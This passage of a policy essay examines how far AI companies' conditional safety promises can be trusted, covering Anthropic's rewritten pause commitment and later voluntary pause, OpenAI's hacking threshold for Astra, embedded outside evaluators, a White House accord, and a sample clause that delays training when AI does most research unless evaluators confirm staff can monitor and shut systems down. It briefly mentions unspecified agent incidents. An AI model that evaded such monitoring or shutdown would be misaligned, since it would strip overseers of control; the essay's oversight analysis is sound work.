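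The critics are right that people had good reason to rely on the promise. Anthropic had always called the policy a living document, so it arguably broke no rule by rewriting it. But its employees shouldn't have described the company as tied to a mast when it could release itself whenever its own directors agreed. Anthropic could also have predicted the competition in 2023 and included a condition about rivals then. In its favour, the company announced the change openly, and it says it rejected defining the higher safeguards so that they were easy to meet, which would have kept the promise in name only.

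### Pauses that nobody had promised

OpenAI also has a policy with thresholds. In August 2026 it said it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the "critical" level for hacking ability, and it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls, Reuters reported. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that the model had reached that level. Two days later it began releasing a version that refuses advanced hacking requests. Crossing the threshold therefore briefly delayed the release and restricted the model's use, but didn't stop the release. This is reasonable if the restrictions work, although OpenAI itself decided they were good enough.

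OpenAI paused other training during the summer and autumn, mostly in response to the agent incidents described earlier. Anthropic then went further without any incident. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that on 30 November Amodei announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models. He also moved the early training of the next model from November to January and introduced a 14-day wait before the company uses a newly trained model to research its successors. According to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA*, Anthropic will review the delay in January and extend it if the company isn't satisfied with its progress.

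Anthropic did this nine months after dropping its promise to pause, which is good evidence against the view that companies will slow down only if they have promised to. But the public can't rely on a pause that the company can end whenever it likes. Anthropic's shares had begun trading on 19 November, and new shareholders may be less patient than Amodei, who called the delays costly.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) hopes that other companies will copy such measures. He asks people who join Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices persuaded them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi likes the idea but objects that Anthropic also encourages others to race towards superintelligence, and that even its own standards are far too low. Anthropic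 could be both spreading safety practices and encouraging a race. Amodei's only evidence is his own account of recruitment, which doesn't show whether rivals would copy a practice that delayed them by several months.

### Letting outsiders check

Amodei promised in September to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match him. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a team from METR access similar to an employee's. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the six evaluators can't see customers' data, legal advice or, in general, the design of the models. But Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can only remove information in a few categories agreed in advance, and METR can say publicly if it thinks the company has removed too much.

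Tom's Hardware reports in *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* that METR takes no money from AI companies and that OpenAI had not yet presented a plan of its own. Anthropic does pay another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has set standards for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

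Anthropic compares the evaluators to the government examiners who work inside large banks. Jacob Krell, of the security firm Suzu Labs, thinks the comparison counts against the company. He points out in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of established practice, and that six people can't audit a leading AI company. He is probably right that they will miss things, but having six people who can publish what they find is much better than having none.

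The White House accord of 29 September covers more companies but is vaguer. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes it as a single page that six companies signed voluntarily. They agreed to monitor their models for dangerous behaviour, have an internal team check the monitoring, and hire an outside auditor. An independent committee of each company's board would then review the audits and enforce any corrections. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism.

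The committee is the most promising part, because directors, unlike most ethics boards, can replace a chief executive. But its members also have duties to shareholders, who may not want a delay. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies and the government set some dates on 3 December. The companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year, and "will aim" to have the committees meet by 31 January 2027. These promises don't depend on any forecast, and outsiders will soon be able to check whether the companies have kept them.

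Governments can also make promises enforceable. Under California's SB 53, a 2025 law, large developers must publish a safety framework and can face a fine of up to $1 million for each failure to follow it. They can still change the framework, but they must publish and justify the change. Anthropic handles such legal requirements in separate documents, so the law may not cover a promise that appears only in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Amodei now wants broader legislation, including mandatory audits and limits on how quickly AI systems can improve themselves.

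### A sample clause

Suppose the AI company's board wants a promise that would help if AI began to do the company's own research. It could propose this clause to the directors, who have the authority to adopt it:

> If AI systems did at least half of the company's research in the past three months without human direction, the company will wait 90 days before it starts training a more capable model, unless outside evaluators confirm sooner that staff can monitor and shut down those systems. After 90 days, training may start only if an independent committee of directors approves it and publishes its reasons alongside the evaluators' objections.

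The clause also needs rules for applying it.

| Term | Rule |
|---|---|
| Trigger | AI does half of the research without human direction |
| Evidence standard | Evaluators judge 400 tasks drawn at random from the company's records, and the company's own models can't do the judging |
| Default if evidence is missing | The trigger counts as met if the company hasn't supplied the records within 30 days |
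| Who decides | The evaluators decide whether the trigger is met, and the directors' committee enforces the delay |
| Review date | Every six months, with any change taking effect at the next review |
| Cost of withdrawal | Six months' public notice and the loss of a large deposit held by a trust |

A sample of 400 tasks gives a margin of error of about five percentage points, so cautious evaluators should treat the trigger as met when the share in the sample reaches 45%. They should also give large tasks a higher chance of being sampled, because the company could otherwise lower the share by recording a hundred small AI tasks as one. If each task takes three hours to judge, the sample takes 1,200 hours, which is full-time work for two or three people, or nearly half of a team the size of METR's.

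If AI changes little, it might continue to do around 10% of the research. The company would then never have to delay training and would pay only for the evaluators. It would also learn how its researchers use AI, which it might want to know anyway.

If change is moderate, AI might do half of the research by handling routine coding and tests, while the models improve no faster than before. The clause would then cause a false alarm. The delay should be short if the evaluators can soon confirm that staff can shut the systems down, but it could still be expensive. Anthropic's threshold would avoid this delay because ordinary automation doesn't meet it. But a company that waits until AI can replace all its researchers, or until progress has doubled, gets much less warning.

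If change is radical, the share might jump from 20% to 80% within weeks. With quarterly samples and 30 days to supply the records, the delay could begin as late as four months after the share passed 50%. If research was running at ten times its usual speed, the company would have made more than three years of ordinary progress by then. The evaluators should therefore take monthly samples once the share passes 25%. The 26% that Anthropic reported for August 2026 wouldn't count towards the share, because people supervised that work.

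Even with monthly samples, a 90-day delay at one company wouldn't stop a careless rival. The clause has a time limit because Anthropic's experience suggests that a company won't keep an open-ended promise to pause if its rivals carry on. In a race, the main benefit would be a public warning from people with access to the evidence, which might persuade governments to act. The clause is therefore a fairly good precaution against moderate change and a useful way to warn of radical change, but it would offer little protection if several companies were racing to automate their research.

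### Whether conditional promises are too easy to escape

Many people would object that companies can easily get out of such promises. A company can deny that the trigger has been met, rewrite the promise, or break it.

A company can most easily deny that a trigger has been met when the trigger is ambiguous and the company judges it itself. Anthropic wrote in July that its threshold for automated research had "proven difficult to operationalize". Evaluators would also find hard cases under the sample clause, such as a task in which a person only chose the question. But the company couldn't decide those cases in its own favour, and it would gain nothing by hiding its records.

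Anthropic rewrote its promise to pause. A notice period prevents a company from doing this at the last moment. If the company in the example gave notice on the day it saw the trigger coming, the clause would still apply for six months, which is longer than the 90-day delay. The company could still withdraw years in advance, but it would have to do so publicly and lose its deposit. Outsiders would then know they could no longer rely on the promise.

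To see when a company would break its promise, suppose it cares only about money. Let G be what it would gain by training during the delay, q the probability that outsiders would find out, and L what it would then lose, including the deposit and customers' trust. It keeps the promise only if

q × L > G

If a company would gain $2 billion by breaking a conditional promise, and outsiders have a 50% chance of finding out, it must stand to lose more than $4 billion if caught for breaking the promise to be a bad bet. If evaluators inside the company raise that chance to 90%, a loss of just over $2.2 billion is enough. A fine of $1 million would make almost no difference. Outside checks therefore make the promise more credible, even when the evaluators have no power to stop the company from breaking it.

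Unconditional promises have the same weakness. Google set up its council without stating any condition and closed it within about a week. A company loses too little by breaking a promise, conditional or not. If a company believed that three more months of training would put it permanently ahead of its rivals, G could be larger than any deposit it could afford. Its board would then need a government that could stop the training.
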